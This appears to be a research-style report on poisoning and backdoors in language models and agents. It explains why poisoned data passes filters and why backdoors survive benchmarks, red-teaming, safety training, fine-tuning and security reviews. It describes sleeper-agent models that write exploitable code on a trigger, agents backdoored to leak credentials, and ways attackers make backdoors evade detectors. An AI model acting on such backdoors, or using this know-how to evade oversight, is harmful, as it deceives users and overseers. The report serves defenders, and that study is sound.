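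That last step may not hold. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoned examples were less effective when many of them fell into the same batch. One very long page might therefore work less well than 250 short ones, depending on how the developer divides and shuffles the text. If so, needing only a few documents does help the attacker, because fewer separate pages have to get through.

Carlini and colleagues offer the best evidence that attackers can get material into training data. For as little as $60, their methods let an attacker know in advance that certain material will enter a public dataset. That material may still not reach a leading developer's final training set, because the developer first selects, filters and removes duplicates from the data, usually without publishing the details. Outsiders, including researchers trying to estimate the risk, therefore can't be sure what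 survives.

Anthropic also argues that publishing research on poisoning should help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. The defender can still act on the research and adapt to the attack, while the attacker can't revise examples that are already in the data. The backdoor also has to survive any later training.

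Defenders act after the attacker has planted the poison, which is an advantage only if they search for it. A developer who keeps the training data can search it again whenever a better detection method appears, and any poison will still be there. A developer who has discarded the data, or never recorded where it came from, can inspect only the model. The attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

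A dishonest publisher can run the public detection tools on a poisoned model and adjust it until it passes before releasing it. A company that downloads the model can then inspect it, but has no training data to search and often no clean version of the same model for comparison.

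## Why can poisoned data pass screening?

Developers can screen training data with data-level defences, which either remove suspicious examples or alter every example before training. Each defence relies on an assumption about poisoned examples: that they are common enough to turn up in a sample, that they contain odd words, that a reader would object to them, or that a model processes them differently from clean data. Poisoned examples that don't fit the assumption can get through.

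### Reading a random sample

The simplest check is for people to read some of the data. If a share p of the documents is poisoned, a random sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* learned its backdoor from 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens of text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean ones were of similar length, there were about 155 million documents in all, and a random review of 10,000 would have about a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one. For an even chance of finding one, reviewers would have to read about 430,000 documents, which would take one person more than three years of full-time work at one document a minute.

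If the clean documents were on average half as long as assumed, there would be twice as many of them, and the chance would fall to about 0.8%. The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising poison when they see it. They would probably notice a page of gibberish, but not an article that slightly favours one company.

Sampling is far more useful for small fine-tuning datasets. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor in a customer-service agent with 100 poisoned examples, 2.5% of the data. A random review of 100 examples from that dataset would include at least one poisoned example about 92% of the time.

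### Filters for words and content

Software can check every document, so rarity alone no longer keeps poisoned data hidden. A keyword filter removes examples that contain listed words, so it misses anything nobody thought to list. A word-frequency filter flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data compared with a reference dataset. This works if the attacker has repeated an unusual word. When Draganov and colleagues tried such a filter on an ordinary backdoor dataset, in which the trigger was an odd inserted word, it removed every poisoned example and no clean ones.

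A trigger made of ordinary words is much harder to filter. ONION, a defence that checks inputs while a model is in use, relies on a similar assumption to these filters. It deletes words that make a text much less predictable. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a 7-billion-weight model with four question-answering datasets. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the attack success rate was still 93% to 99% with ONION. Even when the triggers were rare words, the rate was 91% to 96% on three of the datasets, though it was 6% on the fourth. ONION also lowered the model's accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

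A language model can judge whether each example looks suspicious, which can catch poison that word counts miss. On one dataset about Israeli dishes, which teaches a model a hidden association, Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter found none of the poisoned examples, while a judge given a description of the attack found all of them. A judge without such a description caught every example of the odd-word backdoor, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

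Poisoned examples can get past a language-model judge if nothing in them looks wrong. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested such a judge and three anomaly detectors on poisoned examples that resembled ordinary, relevant answers. Most of the set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned.

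### Outliers inside a trained model

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it produces an answer. A network that has learned a backdoor has also learned to detect the trigger, so a feature that is faint in the data may be prominent in these representations. In 2018, researchers proposed two ways to use this.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For all the examples with a given label, they find the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each example gets the outlier score

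score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the example's representation and R̄ is the average for that label. They remove the highest-scoring examples and train again from scratch. The method provably separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ terms are the average representations of the two groups, σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The required gap between the averages is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and 77σ when 0.1% is. The method may work with smaller gaps, but this guarantee becomes harder to meet as poison becomes rarer.

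In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time. After the method removed the outliers and the network was retrained, success rates fell to within one percentage point of those for a clean network. Applying the same statistics directly to the pixels did not find the poison.

Activation clustering starts from a similar idea. A poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign may get the same label, but the network uses different features to assign it. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the activations of the last hidden layer, group them by label, compress them to ten dimensions and split each label's examples into two clusters. The algorithm produces two clusters even from clean data, so the defender must decide whether either is poisoned. A very small cluster is suspicious.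 A more reliable test is to train a new model without the cluster and see how it classifies the excluded examples. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, the "speed limit" labels were probably false.

Chen and colleagues detected nearly all the poison in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but in those tests at least 10% of the target class was poisoned, and the poisoned examples had wrong labels. Both methods rely on poison forming a distinct minority within its class. Clean-label poison may not do so, because its ordinary features belong to that class.

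*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested whether spectral signatures could find 100 poisoned images among 800 when the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. Although the defence was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images, it found none of the poisoned ones for most pairs of classes. Activation clustering also works poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors.

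GradSentry scores each example separately by calculating how it would change the weights of the model's output layer and measuring how widely that change spreads across different directions. Poisoned examples should produce a more dispersed change because they teach the normal task and the trigger's effect at once. In 16 combinations of dataset and attack, including the biblical style, GradSentry caught every poisoned example and cut the attack success rate to 0%. Its F1 scores on one dataset imply that 42% to 46% of the examples it removed were clean, but models trained on the remaining data were about as accurate as before.

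These are strong results for ordinary backdoors. But all the attacks made the model add the same misleading link to its answer, and 10% of the data was poisoned by default. An unexpected link gives the output layer something conspicuous to learn. It is not yet known whether GradSentry can find poisoned examples whose answers look normal.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues built their Phantom Transfer attack to test data-level defences against that kind of poison. In their scenario, an AI lab fine-tunes a model on general requests and short answers to make it more concise. This works, but the training also makes the model favour a subject the attacker has chosen. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. To measure the attack's success, the team asked the model to name its favourite religion, president, leader or country, using 50 versions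 of the question, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

The team tested 11 defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some used information that no real defender could expect to have. One word-frequency filter compared the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset, and one judge was given a full description of the attack and its target. Another defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. The team also tested SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, and isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 Mini after each defence.

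| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, with clean version | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Language-model judge | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Judge with full description | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
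| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

No defence stopped the attack for all four targets. The word-frequency filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, roughly the same rate as for clean ones. The same types of filter had caught every example of the odd-word backdoor.

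Paraphrasing is meant to remove poison that depends on exact wording. It helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. For three of the targets, it cut the success rate by more than half compared with the control, although the rate for the UK rose. It helped less with the full-size GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan in 60% of its answers. With only 50 questions per target, differences of around ten points could be due to chance.

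The failure of the four outlier methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The datasets were fully poisoned unless the paper says otherwise, so the methods may have had no clean majority to compare the poison against. They also used representations from a general-purpose text encoder, whereas Tran and colleagues used a network trained on the poisoned data because that training amplifies the poison's signal.

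The attack has other limits. It steers a model's preferences, and the team did not test whether similar data could teach more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code. It works during fine-tuning, and its effect depends on the share of poisoned data, so adding a lot of clean data should weaken it. The results also vary unpredictably between targets. Among the 30 public figures targeted, the success rate rose by at least 20 percentage points for only four in the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, six in the middle one and eight in the largest.

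In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues poisoned only half of a dataset to plant a preference for Catholicism that appeared when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The fully informed judge and paraphrasing also failed to stop this attack. Planting a preference for Reagan that appeared when a prompt mentioned Catholicism worked much worse. The researchers say the poisoned examples looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

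### A pattern across examples

Most of these filters judge each example separately. Phantom Transfer suggests that harm can lie in a pattern across thousands of examples, each acceptable on its own. The classifier trained on the poisoned data supports this, since it was only about 30% accurate at labelling single examples as clean or as poisoned for one of the four targets, compared with 20% for guessing.

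A simple calculation shows how a signal this weak could still matter. Suppose the poison shifts some feature of each answer, such as the warmth of its tone, by an average of δ, while answers naturally vary by σ. The average of n answers varies by only σ/√n, so the shift stands out by

δ√n / σ

standard errors. If δ is 2% of σ, nobody could see the shift in a single answer. Across 52,000 answers, the size of the full dataset, it amounts to about 4.6 standard errors. Training combines small influences from every example in a similar way, so a model could learn a pattern that a judge reading the same examples would miss. This is only a sketch, because nobody has yet identified which features carry Phantom Transfer's effect.

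Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, cite an experiment by Dixit in which training on recordings of AI agents still taught misbehaviour after every harmful action had been removed. Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, so correctly classifying each clean example doesn't show that the full dataset is safe.

If the signal is in the whole dataset, a defender can look for it there. Jürß and Liò turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same request, and average the differences over the dataset:

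signature = (1/n) Σ (φ(aᵢ) − φ(rᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the suspect answer, rᵢ is the clean one, and φ converts text to numbers. The method then searches a large vocabulary for the 20 terms closest to the signature. When the defender had a clean version of the model that wrote the answers, at least one of these terms was related to the hidden target for 97% of the datasets, and false matches to other targets occurred in 7% of comparisons. With clean answers from different models, the figures were 57% and 11%, and the correlation between the method's verdicts and the true targets fell from 0.83 to 0.46 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

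The signature often points to a general subject, such as religion, and can't show whether the data favours or opposes it. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets, each with one target. If a tenth of the examples were poisoned, the average shift would be about a tenth as large and much harder to distinguish from differences in style.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how training on a dataset will change a model. They average the model's internal representations of the examples and add that average to its activations while it answers test questions. If its answers shift towards a subject, training on the data may have the same effect. Keyword filters and a language-model judge had found nothing in the data the researchers tested.

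| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly for three of the four subjects, but it badly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York when the rate collapsed. The team also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, but a defender couldn't pick the best strength without already knowing the right answer. The method might be useful for flagging datasets that need a closer look, but it is not accurate enough to show that a dataset is safe.

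### Rewriting the data

Defenders can also rewrite every training example, so they don't have to decide which ones are poisoned. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a method that improves on plain paraphrasing. For each training example, software retrieves similar harmless examples from a trusted collection. A language model imitates them to write a safe version, and the developer fine-tunes on the new dataset.

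They tested this on five backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 74.6%. Plain paraphrasing reduced it to 41.0%, and rewriting with trusted examples reduced it to 30.7%. The best defence that didn't rewrite the data reduced it to 49.0%. The paper's headline 51% improvement over earlier defences is a relative reduction, not a fall of 51 percentage points.

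Rewriting also helped when harmful examples without a trigger made up 2% of a fine-tuning dataset. After fine-tuning on this data, the four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. The new defence reduced this to 26% to 35%, while plain paraphrasing left it at 58% to 73%. But the defence did not restore the models' original safety. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of harmful requests before poisoning and 33% after fine-tuning on the rewritten data.

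The defence added modest overhead. In one test, rewriting the data, training the model and running it took 38.5% longer in total than with no defence. When the team rewrote a clean dataset, models trained on it did at least as well, on average across seven ability tests, as models trained on the original. These were small fine-tuning jobs, and the team did not measure the overhead of rewriting pretraining text.

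Halloran and Bhatt also present a proof that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, though it doesn't show how much more likely. They did not test the method on Phantom Transfer. The method might work better there than the plain paraphrasing that Draganov and colleagues tried, but its strength is steering harmful text towards harmless text, and Phantom Transfer's examples already look harmless.

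### What provenance adds

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. Checking it can help when poisoned data looks normal and content filters miss it. A developer can refuse data from an unknown source, or use hashes to detect changes made since a trusted copy was saved. If one example turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove everything else from the same supplier, including examples that would pass every filter.

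The record can't show that the original data wasn't already poisoned, for example by a dishonest employee at a reputable supplier. Checking the source of every document in a web-scale collection is also difficult. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, lists verifying dataset provenance at scale as an open research problem.

Knowing where data came from doesn't automatically reveal which source is bad. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier defences, including one based on provenance, that look for data that harms a model's performance. They point out that this approach doesn't suit backdoors, because the developer has no test inputs containing the trigger and so would see no drop in performance.

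Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model. One practical reason comes from Jürß and Liò, whose method worked much better when the defender could get clean answers from the model that had written the suspect ones. A reliable provenance record would identify that model.

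## Why can a poisoned model pass testing and safety training?

A developer who finds nothing wrong with the training data, or never had access to it, can still test the finished model. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, measure its abilities, and red teams try to make it fail. Most developers also train a language model further to make it helpful and safe. This extra training might remove a backdoor that nobody knows about. But a backdoor can survive both the tests and the extra training if neither includes its trigger.

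### Scores on ordinary inputs

Suppose that a share q of a benchmark's questions happen to contain the trigger, and that a poisoned model scores a on ordinary questions and b on those with the trigger. Its overall score is

(1 − q)a + qb

If the trigger is unusual, no test question contains it (q = 0), so the model's score is just its score on questions without the trigger (a), however badly it behaves when the trigger appears. Even if one question in a thousand contained the trigger, the score could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

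A poisoned model can score about as well as a clean one on ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in command-line agents through pretraining data and compared poisoned and clean models with 4 billion weights. On five general benchmarks, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. After all later training, the agents with the more effective kind of poison wrote exactly the right command for 11.5% of ordinary test requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Those poisoned agents produced the attacker's command for 0.0% of the same requests.

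Benchmark scores can even favour a poisoned model over a clean one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, with and without poison. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned one 75% and the one fine-tuned without poison 50%. Both fine-tuned models lost some of those points by answering in the wrong format, and the team suspects that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied. The figures are rough with so few questions, but ordinary fine-tuning clearly changed the score more than the poison did.

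Red-teaming covers stranger inputs than a benchmark does, but it may still miss a narrow backdoor. People who look for jailbreaks usually get clues, because a failed attempt may draw out a partial answer that they can build on. A narrow backdoor may offer no such clues, since the model answers normally until the whole trigger is present. Red-teaming can miss other hidden behaviour too. Anthropic describes a model, deliberately trained by researchers to pursue a hidden objective, that withstood "black box" red-teaming, in which testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that an insider could poison a safety classifier, a model that screens requests for harmful content, with little visible loss on robustness tests. Those tests used fixed sets of attacks, however, and real red-teamers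 might have noticed more.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester could instead try every possible trigger. A language model's vocabulary might contain 50,000 tokens, so the number of three-token sequences is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

or 125 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years. The tester would also have to know that the trigger was three tokens long and recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared. And if the trigger is a topic or a writing style, a list of token sequences is the wrong place to look.

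That figure is too pessimistic for many backdoors, because it applies only when a single exact sequence triggers the behaviour. If K of the N possible sequences trigger it, a tester who picks sequences at random needs about N/K attempts on average. For example, if any of 100 tokens works in each of the three positions, K is 100³, or one million, and the expected number of attempts falls to 125 million. At the same speed, that takes about 35 hours.

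Some real triggers tolerate variation. Hu and colleagues used a family of file paths with a common feature as one trigger. After the first stage of later training, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of tasks with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, and on 92.2% of tasks with paths that had. Other triggers are much more exact. When Souly and colleagues gave one poisoned Llama model phrases similar to its trigger, it behaved normally 93% of the time. They also found that a model poisoned in pretraining reacted to some similar phrases at first but largely stopped after a little more clean training, while the actual trigger still worked. A backdoor planted early may therefore be harder to find by the time anyone tests the model.

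### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. In one, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave a certain year and inserted exploitable flaws if it gave the following year. In the other, a fixed marker in the prompt made the model repeat a hostile sentence instead of answering.

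The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for giving such answers. Adversarial training searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised the models for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like a clean model when it was absent.

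In the small classifier from earlier, safety training on prompts without the trigger leaves the trigger's weight v unchanged, which suggests why a backdoor can survive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives a similar explanation: safety training probably provides little gradient signal (information about which weights to change) for removing the mechanism behind the backdoor.

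Adversarial training should do better because it looks for bad behaviour, but it may find only inputs that resemble the trigger. Penalising the model on those can teach it to tell them apart from the real trigger, while it still misbehaves on the real one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that in some settings models did become better at recognising the trigger, and near misses were less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. In the search calculation, this makes K smaller, so the backdoor is even harder for a tester to hit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the change as the model learning to conceal its deceptive intent. The result doesn't require that interpretation, since a narrower trigger would look the same from outside whether or not the model had any intent.

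Larger models kept their backdoors better, but *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, points out that the study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues add that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models. The backdoors also persisted more in models that had learned them together with hidden written reasoning.

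Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors deliberately and had full control of the training, so their study doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves or how many malicious models are in circulation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* draws a narrower conclusion, that further training on a model's behaviour is not a dependable way to clean it. This is still useful to anyone who downloads a model.

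### Can ordinary training remove a backdoor?

Safety training can sometimes weaken a backdoor. In 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this on models they had poisoned to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For an open model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

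This training never included the trigger, but it targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would have to guess. In another of their experiments, all the poison came at the beginning of fine-tuning, and about 100,000 harmless examples unrelated to the planted behaviour then reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

The small classifier doesn't explain these results. In a real network, inputs with and without the trigger pass through many of the same weights, so training on one kind also changes how the model handles the other. The size of this effect probably depends on the planted behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, a 2024 study of pretraining poisoning by Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors for producing gibberish survived later training, while most of those for jailbreaking did not. Safety training directly teaches a model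 to refuse harmful requests, which may counteract a jailbreak backdoor but not a gibberish one.

A small personal replication from March 2026, a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found backdoors very easy to remove from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass through 1,000 examples planted the backdoor almost completely, and another pass through 1,000 removed it. The post suggests that resistance to removal appears only in larger models. But the second dataset seems to have been the first with the hostile answers replaced by good ones, so it still contained the trigger. Training on the trigger with normal answers lowers v directly, but only a defender who already knows the trigger can do this.

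*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a more demanding replication, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was again a repeated hostile sentence, and every model produced it whenever the trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger, by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers, which have nothing to do with safety.

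| Model | Training that planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Answers written with hidden reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion weights | Answers written without reasoning | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| 70 billion weights | Hidden reasoning, different training algorithm (SOAP) | Did not remove it | Removed it |
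| 8 billion weights | Answers written with hidden reasoning | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion weights | Answers written without reasoning | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model and had been planted without hidden reasoning, although the 2024 study would suggest that backdoors are harder to remove from large models and when planted with hidden reasoning. The researchers call this only weak evidence about size, because other replications with small models found fragile backdoors. They also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

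The pirate training evidently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped training when the backdoor was weakest would have thought it was gone, even after testing the model with the right trigger.

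The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, also made a large difference. In the 70-billion-weight models, pirate answers removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 updates at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates also reduced the models' ability on other tasks by a fair amount, though the researchers think further training would restore most of it. They predict that pirate answers would also have removed the backdoors in the original study, but nobody has reported trying this on those models.

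### Backdoors in agents

Agents provide a more realistic test because developers often train somebody else's model to do a job. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with coding models that had a backdoor for leaking a user's credentials. In their scenario, the developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 recordings of successful programming work, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs.

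| Model | Attack success before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of a task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the increase could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a model to withstand later training. A version of the 7-billion-weight model prepared this way still had an attack success rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. It solved 9% of the tasks on a standard programming benchmark, the same as the unprepared version.

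So the typical result for a crude backdoor may be a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do. Boisvert and colleagues' results had already suggested this, though on different tasks. Their agents' attack success rates stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues tested whether their backdoor survived three stages of clean training after pretraining: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The last two stages made little difference to the attack success rate. With the more effective trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent's rate was about 92% after the first stage and stayed within a percentage point of that through the other two. With the rare-string trigger, it was 13.1% after the first stage and slightly lower at the end.

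Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, and Hu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models better retain rare associations through later training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for their poison, which made models favour one company or product without any trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The lack of a trigger might explain the difference, because ordinary instruction data can correct a general preference more directly than a response to a trigger it never contains. But the models, behaviours and training data also differed, and there is no reliable rule yet about whether size makes a backdoor harder to remove.

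Corrective training can also hide a problem from the people testing whether it worked. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes models that had learned to misbehave broadly from bad training data. Evans tried diluting that data with good examples, fine-tuning the models afterwards to correct them, and adding prompts that gave the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. But the context in which they had learned to misbehave had become a trigger that nobody had planted, and they often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled it.

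### Backdoors that appear after the test

The backdoors described so far already work when the tester examines the model, but others stay inactive until the user changes the weights. A company might thoroughly test a model it downloads and then fine-tune it, so the model its customers use is not the one it tested. Even a test with the correct trigger could find nothing wrong with the downloaded model, and the same trigger could work on the fine-tuned one.

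Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with an image model in *Dormant Backdoor*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference. They fine-tuned the model on five image collections that the attacker had not used. This activated the backdoor: the trigger worked on less than 1% of test images before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images was within two percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. For comparison, they also planted an ordinary BadNets backdoor, which fine-tuning weakened. Its attack success rate fell from above 90% on all five collections to between 4% and 64%.

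Li, Wang and colleagues report that the dormant model can evade existing backdoor detectors before fine-tuning. A company that scans a model only when it arrives could therefore miss the backdoor. The main results cover one image model design, fine-tuned with LoRA, so the attack may not work as well on a language model or with other forms of training.

Compression raises the same problem. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often round its weights to fewer digits, a process called quantisation. Each weight changes only slightly, but there are billions of them, and the rounded model is again a different function from the one the publisher released. In principle, a backdoor can be inactive at full precision and active after rounding, so tests of the full-precision version wouldn't reveal it.

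A backdoor can also go undetected without being designed to hide. Hu and colleagues' attack had a low success rate straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught them that format, so someone who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of it.

### What testing can establish

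Testing gives good evidence about inputs like the ones in the test. If a tester draws n inputs at random from some population and sees no failures, the true failure rate p is unlikely to be above the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.1% of inputs of the kind tested. Zhan and colleagues saw no leaks in 100 cases without the trigger, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%. These limits apply only to the kind of input the tester sampled, and an attacker who knows the trigger chooses inputs of a different kind.

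The choice of test inputs therefore matters more than their number. A tester can find a trigger that appears in ordinary work by using realistic material. The largest agent ran the attacker's command in about half of single attempts when it encountered Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger. A company whose own files contained such paths would probably see the behaviour within a few trial tasks, as long as somebody checked which commands the agent ran. A standard benchmark with made-up files would be much less likely to reveal it.

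Testing many different tasks also matters more than repeating one. With the rare-string trigger, the same agent ran the command in 1.8% of single attempts. If every task had carried that risk, about 44% of tasks would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of tasks. A tester who repeated one task many times could easily have picked one on which the backdoor never activated, even with the trigger present.

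A developer who suspects a particular trigger, perhaps because an incident report mentions it, can test for it directly and compare the result with an unpoisoned model. Testing can also reveal a broad loss of robustness if there is a baseline. These results hold only for the weights tested, so after fine-tuning or compression the developer needs to repeat the tests on the version that people will use.

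## Why can a poisoned model pass a software security review?

A company that adopts an AI model often puts it through the same security review as other software. Reviewers look for known vulnerabilities, malicious code, unauthorised changes and excessive access. A backdoor in a model's weights is none of these, so reviewers can do every check correctly and still approve a poisoned model.

### Learned behaviour instead of code

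Malicious code in a model file is a well-understood risk, as Microsoft notes, but poisoning changes the weights and leaves the code alone.

The small classifier from earlier shows what a code reviewer would see. Its program computes

s = w·x + v·z

where z is 1 if the trigger is present and v is the weight on the trigger. Suppose v is 0 in a clean model and 10 in a poisoned one, and an input's ordinary features give w·x = −4. Without the trigger, both models give the attacker's label a probability of about 2%. With the trigger, the clean model still gives it 2%, but the poisoned one gives it 99.8%. The line of code is identical in the two models and contains no mistake. The only difference is a number in a data file, and 10 is as valid there as 0. A large model has billions of such numbers, none of them labelled, so a reviewer who opened the file would not know which to question.

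Vulnerability databases list known flaws in particular versions of products, so they have no entry for a backdoor that nobody has reported. Once a backdoor is reported, security tools can recognise the poisoned model file by its hash. But fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash and may leave the backdoor working, so a list of bad hashes would miss any model built from the poisoned one.

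There may also be no unauthorised change to find. If the poison was in public data, authorised staff ran the approved program on the approved dataset. Banerjee, an AI policy researcher, describes an accidental case that required no break-in. Grok 4 had learned from posts on X that contained a lot of jailbreak material by one well-known author, and a short phrase associated with that author was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that the author intended this, so it isn't poisoning in the strict sense. Banerjee also gives no success rate for the phrase.

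Checks for excessive access compare what a system is allowed to do with what its job requires. An email assistant needs permission to send email. If a backdoor makes the assistant send a confidential file to an attacker, the assistant uses a permission that the reviewers were right to approve.

### What each control can show

| Control | What it verifies | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning of model files | The file contains no recognisable malicious code that would run when software opens it | How the model responds to any input |
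| Code review and static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) | The training program and the surrounding software contain no visible flaws or hidden commands | What the model learned from its data |
| Vulnerability databases | The software libraries have no known flaws that still need fixing | Flaws that nobody has reported, including any undiscovered backdoor |
| Signatures and hashes | The file has not changed since a particular party signed it or recorded its hash | Whether the model was already poisoned at that point |
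| Component inventories | Which models, datasets and libraries the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete, and whether the listed data is clean |
| Access control | Only approved people and programs can change the data, code and weights | Whether those people are honest, and whether outside data was clean when it arrived |
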